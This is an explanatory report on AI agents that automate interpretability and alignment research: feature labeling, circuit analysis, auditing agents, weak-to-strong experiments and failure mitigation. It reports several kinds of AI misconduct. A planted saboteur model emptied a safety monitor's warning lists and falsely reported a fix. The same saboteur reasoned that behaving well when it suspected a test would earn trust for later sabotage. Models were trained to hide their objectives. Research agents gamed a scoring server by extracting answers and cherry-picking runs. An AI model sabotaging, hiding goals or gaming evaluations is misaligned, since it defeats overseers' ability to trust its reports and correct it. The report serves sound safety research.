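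Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons favour probes. A probe needs examples of a concept somebody has already thought of, while a list of labelled features might reveal one that nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Choi and colleagues report that their labels helped users find previously unknown false associations behind a model's mistakes, although those labels described neurons and needed no SAE. Google DeepMind released a new collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on SAEs leading to discoveries that people couldn't have made more simply, and there is still little published evidence of such discoveries.

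Labeling also differs from sequencing in that the human genome has a fixed length, while the number of features in a network depends on the SAE. Paulo and colleagues worked with SAEs of 16,000 and 131,000 features per layer for the same network, Gemma 2 9B. A laboratory could therefore label every feature in an SAE and still not know what share of the network it had explained.

### What researchers use in 2026

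Much of the work in 2026 still labels SAE features, but some of it skips parts of the loop. Meng and colleagues train a language model to write a label straight from a feature's direction, without collecting excerpts. The best version's labels agreed with existing ones for 52% to 80% of features, depending on the test set. Larger models did better, which is some evidence that this tool improves as AI improves. But the existing labels came from the full loop, so agreement doesn't show that either label is right.

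*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does without a list of features. One language model turns an activation into a text description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two are trained together and rewarded when the reconstruction is close. Anthropic, where the team works, has used the method in auditing models. Each description covers the network's state at one point in a text, so a price per description would not extend the earlier price series. The method also shares a weakness with SAEs, because a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a plain reading of the description is true.

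The newest published cost per label seems to come from May 2026. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports paying 0.02 cents for an unscored label written in one attempt. EleutherAI's 2024 price for the same step was 0.016 cents. Both used GPT-4o mini, so the lack of change is unsurprising, but it means that nobody has yet shown a fall since 2024.

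Marin-Llobet and Ferrando spent most of their money on better labels. Their agent tests and revises each label four times, which raises the cost to 0.61 cents. One of the revised labels ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are less impressive than they sound, because one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time even if they and the original were all equally good. The gain may come mainly from having five labels to choose from.

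They also project that the same procedure would cost 12.4 cents per feature with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. But their projection for GPT-4o mini is about a third of what they actually paid, so the real cost with GPT-5.4 could be closer to 40 cents. That is about three times the cost per label of the methods EleutherAI set out to replace.

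## AI agents that run interpretability experiments and audits

Explaining how a network carries out a task takes more than a label for one feature. Researchers study circuits, which are sets of network components that together do one job, usually through many rounds of experiments. AI agents can now run those experiments for less than two dollars per small circuit. Other agents audit whole models for bad behaviour that nobody has described to them in advance. Both kinds of agent produce plausible answers cheaply, but finding out which answers are right is still hard.

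### How an agent studies a circuit

Most circuits consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process information at a single position. Software can already find the heads and MLPs that matter for a task, but people still do most of the slower work of figuring out what each one does.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE for this second job. In one test they gave it ten components that earlier research had linked to addition in the language model Llama-3-8B, which can complete prompts of the form "A+B+C=". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing the thinking, the agent studied one attention head as follows:

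1. **Observe.** It recorded where the head gets its information. At the last position, where the model has to produce the sum, the head drew mostly on the third number, C.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** It proposed that the head was a main route by which C reaches the last position.
3. **Intervene.** If that was right, switching off the head should make the model add badly. The agent switched it off, and accuracy did not fall.
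4. **Revise.** It proposed that the head was a backup, which matters only when two other heads that carry C are out of action. It switched off all three, and accuracy fell well below its level with only the other two off.

The agent's first hypothesis was wrong, even though it fitted everything the agent had observed. An agent that only described its observations, as most feature labellers do, would have stopped at that hypothesis.

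Researchers also use activation patching, a subtler intervention that replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Khan and colleagues patched the head that carries the first number. When they used its output from a sum with a different first number, Llama gave the answer to that other sum 98% of the time.

### Comparing agents with published answers

An obvious way to test such an agent is to give it circuits that experts have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using Claude Opus 4.1 and six published analyses. One of them explains how the small model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received a list of each circuit's components and had to describe the role of each component. In each round it read the latest results,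 wrote three to five hypotheses and chose more experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. GPT-5 then tried to match the agent's descriptions to the experts'.

The agent was competitive with the experts but did not consistently match them. Haklay and colleagues also tested a much simpler system, in which the same Claude model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description in one attempt. It did about as well as the agent, which could design its own experiments, so by this measure the extra experiments did not consistently improve the descriptions.

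Haklay and colleagues argue that the measure itself is poor, partly because Claude may have learned the answers in training. When they asked it about the GPT-2 circuit without letting it run anything, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. On another task, Claude did not claim to know the published work but could guess an algorithm close to the one the experts had found.

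To test whether Claude was using the experimental results, the team mixed scrambled data into them. Performance hardly changed at moderate levels of noise but dropped sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude was not just reciting the answer. Its tolerance of moderate noise could come from memory or from an ability to find the pattern in poor data.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary pieces of text and found that the head gave most of its attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

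One proposed check needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads that an agent groups by function should be interchangeable. A standard measure of how well the heads are grouped runs from −1 to 1. On five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than chance but usually worse than the experts'. This test would be cheap to repeat, but it checks only whether heads belong together, not whether the agent's description of the group is true.

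Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's label-revising agent seemed to gain more from repeated experiments, but it had no held-out test. It rewrote each label to improve the label's weakest scores, and the best label was then chosen using those same scores.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided memorised and doubtful answers by using circuits whose workings are known by design. They took 84 small networks from InterpBench, an existing collection. Its makers turn a short program into a network, then retrain the network so that its weights look more natural. The programs determine what each of the 163 components does. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so one MLP detects each "x" and one attention head takes the average.

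HyVE had to give each component one of five role tags, describe its role in a sentence, and work out what the whole circuit computes. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Language model | Correct tags | Description score (out of 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without errors | Price per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
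| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | own hardware |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the five tags apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads, and the agent knows which kind of component it is studying. Giving every MLP the most common MLP tag and every head the most common head tag would correctly label 104 of the 163 components (64%) without any experiments. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent earned 59% of the available marks.

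The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. On a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and all three commercial models scored 1.94 out of 2. Two people rated whether the planned experiments would test the hypotheses, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24. But GPT-5.4's code failed nearly half the time, often because of ordinary bugs such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments more often left part of the hypothesis untested.

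Agents can also get the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, the share of tasks Gemini got right fell from 83% to 69%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%. They also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told which ones had been tested.

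The Llama circuit was a more realistic test. Three people rated the agents' descriptions of its ten components. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks in the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that correlate with the right answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but Gemini's reversal suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

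At these prices, explaining one component costs between 21 and 91 cents, roughly 240 to 1,000 times EleutherAI's lowest price for a feature label in 2024. That covers several experiments and not just a description, but it doesn't cover checking the answer. The correct answers for the small networks came from the program, but for Llama the team had to run its own experiments on every component before it could mark the agents' work.

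### Agents that audit whole models

An alignment audit is a search for undesired behaviour or goals in a model. Auditors can't easily tell what they have missed, so researchers test auditing methods with a game in which one team hides a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere taught a model about errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing about this training, and three found the hidden objective.

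People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that played the same game and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

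Some of this gain would come from having more attempts. If runs were independent, at least one would succeed 43% of the time with four runs and 75% of the time with ten. If Anthropic pooled ten or more runs, the right answer may sometimes have been among the findings without being chosen. This comparison is rough, because runs that fixate on the same ideas are not independent. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere.

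Anthropic built two other agents at the same time. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

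Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic researchers released in October 2025, also works through conversations. The user supplies short instructions, called seeds, each describing a situation. One model uses a seed to hold a conversation of several turns with the model being audited, and another scores the transcript for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Because Petri scores failures such as deception and sycophancy, Anthropic researchers can also use it to test new training methods.

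### AuditBench

A single auditing game shows little about which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one version praises only researchers from Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. Before this step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts. The stronger of two methods for training them not to confess cut that to about 2%.

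The auditor was an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most trials, use one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to 11,648 audits. No group of human experts could do that many. Some of the tools made the agent worse:

| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
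| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the agent chooses, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering" | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means that another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Without this help, the same three methods made no difference, mainly because the agent used them too rarely or badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the basic text-continuation tool was available, the agent never tried it.

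Petri scored low partly because most of its standard seeds give the model chances for serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. The transcripts also distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without them.

Interpretability tools helped less than clever prompting. With the list of active SAE features, the agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one in 16, but bulk prompts with chosen opening words found the same behaviour in 15 of 16. However, in 2025 Anthropic had found interpretability tools to be key to winning its auditing game. Both results can be right, because a tool's usefulness depends heavily on how developers trained the model.

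The success of the best tool in the table depended heavily on how the audited models were trained. It found the behaviour in about 85% of audits of models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% for those trained on conversations. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a future one with a real hidden fault would resemble.

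The success rates are also generous because the agent submits ten guesses, and a classifier that is given the answer checks whether any of them is right. A real audit would have no such classifier, so someone would have to investigate all ten.

### An audit with a person in it

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game much closer to Anthropic's normal practice. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had solved the problem.

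Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which, and he judged all of them correctly.

The automated part alone caught only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the warnings were lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into a report and a set of average scores. The researcher succeeded because he read the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The saboteurs also stood out less because the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells. The scores would have been enough to tell the saboteurs from a normal Claude model.

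Two hours is a fairly short time for five models. But Treutlein and colleagues call these saboteurs "overt" because they had not trained the models to avoid detection, and subtler faults would presumably take longer to confirm.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike DNA, which stays the same when a laboratory reads it, a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It could mislead an audit, as a test of one of the saboteurs shows. An invented employee pressed the saboteur to release another AI model outside the company without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur recalled its aim of harming Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. If it was, the saboteur reasoned, refusing might win it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, as a safe model would have,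 so only its reasoning revealed its aim.

One transcript doesn't show how often this happens. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognise tests, and list that as future work. AuditBench's models resist confessing, but researchers did not train them to behave better when audited either. So the success rates so far come from audits where evaluation awareness was not the main obstacle.

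A model that recognises tests could hide most of its misbehaviour from an audit. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of the tests, 2,100 test conversations should contain about 21 examples of misbehaviour. If it recognises 90%, they should contain about two. If it recognises 99%, there is an 81% chance that they contain none. Running more test conversations helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

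One way to counter this is to make tests more realistic. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of real work inside Anthropic, so the auditing agent had to invent tasks realistic enough to trigger the sabotage. It did, but at least one model still suspected a test. Auditors can also read a model's reasoning, as they did in that case, but this works only if the model writes down its real reasons.

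Another approach is steering, which changes the model's internal activity during the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, aims to make models that recognise a test behave as they would in real use. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a different kind of steering, to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. An auditor who steers a model to behave as if the situation were real would therefore need to know that any misbehaviour came from the model and not from the steering.

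Tools that read a model's internal activity might expose a fault that doesn't show in its behaviour. AuditBench offers little support for this so far. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, these tools did slightly worse on average than plain chat. But keeping a secret in conversation is different from recognising a test, so the idea remains largely untested.

### Whether stronger models make validation cheaper

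Khan and colleagues call reliable validation the key obstacle, while Sheshadri and colleagues write that verifying a hypothesis is easy and finding the right one is hard. The difference comes from the tasks. HyVE studies one component at a time and sees examples of what the circuit does, so it has few plausible hypotheses, but testing one takes a well-designed intervention and working code. AuditBench's agent must search a model's entire behaviour. Once it suspects that the model flatters its users, it can check this with a few more conversations, as long as the model behaves the same way under test.

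Stronger models seem to make some validation work cheaper. The three commercial models planned much better experiments than the smaller Qwen model, which scored 0.71 out of 2. Many of the remaining failures were programming errors that better models or better software could remove. But none of these studies repeats the same test with successive generations of one model, so there is no equivalent of NHGRI's price series to show how fast validation is improving.

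An agent can produce a well-grounded hypothesis about a circuit for cents, and AuditBench's agent produced ten guesses in each of more than 11,000 audits. The cost of deciding whether an experiment really supports a hypothesis has not fallen in the same way, and people find this hard to judge themselves. When two trained raters marked HyVE's work, they agreed almost perfectly on whether it had identified the task (0.96 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but their agreement on whether its experiments were sound tests of its claims was only 0.46. It would be hard to hand that judgement over to an AI, because people would often disagree about whether the AI had judged correctly.

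## Nine AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents worked on an alignment problem where a program could score the results, so people did not have to judge every one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored far higher than two human researchers had. The agents' methods did less well when the team tried them in other settings.

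### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study this problem now with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model is trained on those labels. If the strong model only copies the weak model, it will do no better, but it may be able to use what it has already learned to avoid repeating the mistakes.

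*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measures success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR requires three scores on the same test: the teacher's (W), the student's after learning from the teacher (S), and the student's after learning from correct labels (C, the ceiling).

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has closed 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. These percentages are invented, but the PGRs are real. The humans achieved 0.23 and the agents achieved 0.97.

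The measure has two limits. The first is that calculating C requires correct labels, which nobody would have for questions that only a superhuman AI could answer. The second is "pretraining leakage", a concern raised in the 2023 paper. Strong models have already learned from a great deal of human writing, so it may be artificially easy to bring out their abilities in these experiments.

### Two people, then nine agents

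The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Both are small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Wen and colleagues reserved two other tasks, checking maths answers and checking code, for later tests.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then received the code for these methods. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code, and access to a server that scored its predictions. In five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

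*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bounded human comparison". The two people were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had more time. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. Still, the problem isn't easy for people. EleutherAI had earlier tried several changes to weak-to-strong training with the same Qwen teacher and got mostly negative results.

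The $18,000 covered computing and the use of Claude, and comes to about $22 per agent-hour. That may be a fairly ordinary price for agents that train small models. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked for 104 hours to make the same Qwen student a better general assistant, for about $12,000. If all four worked throughout, that is $29 per agent-hour.

Anthropic spent $18,000 and got one method that scored 0.97 and several others that scored lower. The $18,000 doesn't cover the researchers' time, including the "substantial effort" they put into making the tests hard to cheat. The study used only one Claude model, so it can't show whether better agents would produce such methods more cheaply.

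### What the agents invented

Wen and colleagues explain five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The 0.97 method is not among them. The one that scored 0.93 works like this:

1. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The teacher's labels serve only to decide which end of the direction means "better".
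2. It compares the student's implied choices with the teacher's labels. Examples on which they agree count for more in training, and those on which they disagree count for very little.
3. It trains the student briefly on the reweighted examples.
4. It makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.
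5. It repeats the whole process from 16 random starts and averages the answers, leaving out the extremes.

Most of the useful information in this method comes from the student. The study's rules allowed this, but it makes pretraining leakage a bigger worry. The method should work well when the student has already learned from human writing what people tend to prefer, but it might not work on questions that human writing doesn't help answer.

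Another method, which scored 0.78, compares each of the teacher's labels with the student's preference under several differently worded prompts. From this it estimates how likely the label is to be wrong, then trains the student on the corrected labels.

Some of the agents' methods are very simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The human researchers had already tried training on confident labels, but none of their methods scored above 0.23. Details they had no time to explore may matter a great deal. The agents also had an advantage in how they used the scoring server.

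### A test the agents could retake

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces but let the agents submit predictions for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues call the test held-out, though they acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially made it a validation set, which researchers use to tune their methods. The 0.97 is therefore not strictly a held-out result.

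The agents exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- **Picking lucky runs.** One agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), kept the copy that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this.
- **Extracting the answers.** Agents changed their prediction for a single example and checked whether the score went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
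- **Going around the teacher.** In maths, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it. In coding, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- **Recognising the source.** Language models had written the code samples. An agent worked out how to group the samples by model and which groups were more often correct.

Picking lucky runs could raise the PGR more than stealing answers. Suppose the test has 1,000 examples and the gap is 20 percentage points. One extra correct answer then adds 0.005 to the PGR, so five stolen answers add at most 0.025. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of 100 runs will beat the average by about 2.5 points, which adds 0.125 to the PGR, though some of that gain would disappear on new examples.

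Anthropic says it detected such hacks and disqualified the entries, but entries with hacks it missed would have stayed in. After the tests were patched, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

A truly hidden test is a better defence. *Athanor*'s agents did not know their final test existed, and their model scored 48.2 on it, against 47.9 for the manufacturer's own version. Telling agents about a hidden test may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, one of two leading agents memorised the data it was scored on. It stopped after it was told, in a single paragraph, that part of the data was being held back.

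### Maths, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked on anything besides chat by applying two of them to the maths and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code than for maths.

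These results are better evidence than the chat score, because the agents developed the methods without working on these tasks. The results make it unlikely that the best method worked only because of quirks in the chat data.

The hardest test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. One of the agents' methods improved the model's score by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method" in its announcement, but according to the full paper, it was the method that corrects the teacher's labels and scored 0.78. If the paper is right, no one has published a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

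The method depends on how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to the other. Those preferences were weak on Anthropic's production data, which the researchers think is why the method failed. They had asked the model only for a one-token answer, A or B, and suspect that a better way of asking would have revealed stronger preferences.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one trial of one method, though the trial is the only published evidence on whether the work helps a model that people use. If only a method that improves such a model counts as a result, the $18,000 has not yet paid for one.

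No outside group seems to have published a replication, although the code and data are public and a repeat would cost less than many research projects. The closest follow-up is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents train away ten known alignment failures. It uses a separate evaluator to keep the held-out data away from the agents, but it doesn't repeat the weak-to-strong experiment. When Anthropic announced that work in August, it still listed further study of production-grade models as a plan.

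### Vague directions worked best

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The directions were short and deliberately vague. A second team of nine agents got no directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The second team's best PGR was almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat below 0.7. With only one team in each condition, luck may account for part of the difference between the teams' results.

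The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In smaller trials during development, agents with a fixed workflow (propose ideas, make a plan, write code, and so on) did worse than agents with none. The fixed steps led them to start full training runs before they had checked whether an idea was plausible. Agents without a workflow ran quick, small experiments first. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice.

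People proposed research directions, chose the problem and the measure, built the tests, and disqualified results obtained by cheating. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaves out much of this work in *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) when he calls proposing research directions the only meaningful role a human played.

### Can volume replace taste?

Anthropic suggests that agents may need little research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, if they can run a great many cheap experiments, since some will succeed even if most are poor choices. It therefore thinks that evaluation could become the bottleneck. Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, similarly suggests in *Alignment is not solved* letting models try lots of things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

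The first section's formula, (*c* + *v*) / *p*, shows when this makes sense. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and only one in 100 succeeds. If a server checks each attempt for $1, a success costs $11 / 0.01 = $1,100. If a person checks each one for $200, a success costs $21,000. Agents with poor taste can therefore still produce successes at a reasonable cost when checking is nearly free, as it was here. The agents' methods were also easy to follow, and Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have spent inventing them.

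The amount of computing each attempt takes also matters. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste in experiments as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the same score as an expert with half the computing has twice the taste. By this definition, an agent can always make up for weaker taste by running more experiments. An agent with half an expert's taste needs twice as much computing, which is practical with a model that trains in two hours but much less so with a production model.

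Other evidence suggests that volume has limits. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with research that people later published. The agents often chose the same general directions as people but seldom the same concrete approaches, and the proposals that departed from human work tended to be weaker. Using larger groups of agents did not change this. Published research is an imperfect standard, since a good idea that nobody has pursued may count against the agent. But the nine undirected agents in Anthropic's study had a similar problem, producing only a few kinds of idea.

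Anthropic can fairly reply that judging ideas in advance is unreliable. *rTaste* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. This is a good reason to test many ideas instead of just picking the most appealing ones.

Agents don't always use the budget they have. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, one of which was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and a separate computing budget. The agents did all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The original authors reviewed the agents'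 papers and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but a bigger budget would not have helped, because the agents didn't spend what they had.

Leike suggests repeated replication, but a reader replied to his post that science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so a hundred successful replications could provide little more evidence than one.

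Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws the opposite lesson from cheap experiments. He argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries about AI into precise questions and deciding which of them matter, so good taste becomes more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper. He and Anthropic still both expect the scarce skill to be deciding what to measure. People made that decision in the April study, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents start to design the measures, a flaw in one will spread to all the research that optimises against it.

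*Aligning Autoresearch* tests whether agents can take over this work. Researchers at Meta and several universities asked an agent to build benchmarks for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the benchmark the agent built alone, which was therefore far too easy to be useful. When the agent was given a one-sentence human brief for a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Claude scored 83%. When the agent was given detailed human instructions and a chosen set of source material, Claude scored 66%. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, the agent worked alone in only one run, and the researchers expect the results to change as models improve. For now, agents seem to need the most human help with the job that Anthropic expects to become the bottleneck.

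## AI agents that train away ten known alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment with research agents. The agents worked on known faults of language models, such as flattery, deception and made-up facts, and the researchers gave them no access to the test data. For each of ten faults, the agents found a way to train a small model that reduced the fault. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, but the $4 excludes much of an experiment's cost.

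Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner first published this work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The latest version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The team also now claims only that the agents' methods "largely" preserve a model's other abilities, and both changes fit the results better.

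The team chose measurable failures partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about hard-to-supervise tasks. Fixes were judged on benchmarks that people had chosen in advance.

### How the agents worked

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one failure at a time:

1. **Survey.** Four other agents searched the literature and wrote up earlier methods as short recipes for the five to read.
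2. **Proposal.** Each agent compared a few ideas and wrote a short paper about its favourite before it had any results. The system then froze the paper, so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to suit the outcome.
3. **Code review.** A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the agent's code and rejected it if it used benchmark data, or training text from the agent itself or any larger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
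4. **Training.** The code trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training.
5. **Scoring.** A separate program tested the trained model and returned its scores.
6. **Sharing.** The result and the code went onto a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agent then began again, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

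This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. For most failures, the agents tried 150 to 220 methods.

The rule against using text from a larger model is important because an agent could otherwise have trained the small model to imitate Claude. That approach wouldn't help anyone align the most capable model in existence, which has no stronger model to imitate. Most methods instead built their training examples partly from the target model's own answers.

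The best method for reducing deception is an example. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, often states a fact correctly when asked without pressure but denies it under pressure, such as when a user offers a tip for a different answer. The agent collected Gemma's answers without pressure and trained it to give the same answers with pressure added. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict whatever it reads, so the agent also wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained Gemma to accept the true statements and correct the false ones.

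In April, agents worked out some of the right answers from their scores. In August, they submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw a test question. But they knew which benchmarks the team was using and how well each method did on each one, so they could still tailor their methods to those benchmarks.

### Headroom closed, and why the mean is geometric

For each benchmark, the team measured the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method had gained:

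headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training. If a model starts at 60% and reaches 80%, it has gained 20 of the 40 points available, so the headroom closed is 50%.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. For two benchmarks, that is the square root of one result multiplied by the other. Here is how it treats three invented methods that have the same ordinary average:

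| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Method C is probably fitted to the peculiarities of one benchmark and doesn't fix the underlying fault. An ordinary average would give an agent no reason to prefer A to C, but under a geometric mean a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve.

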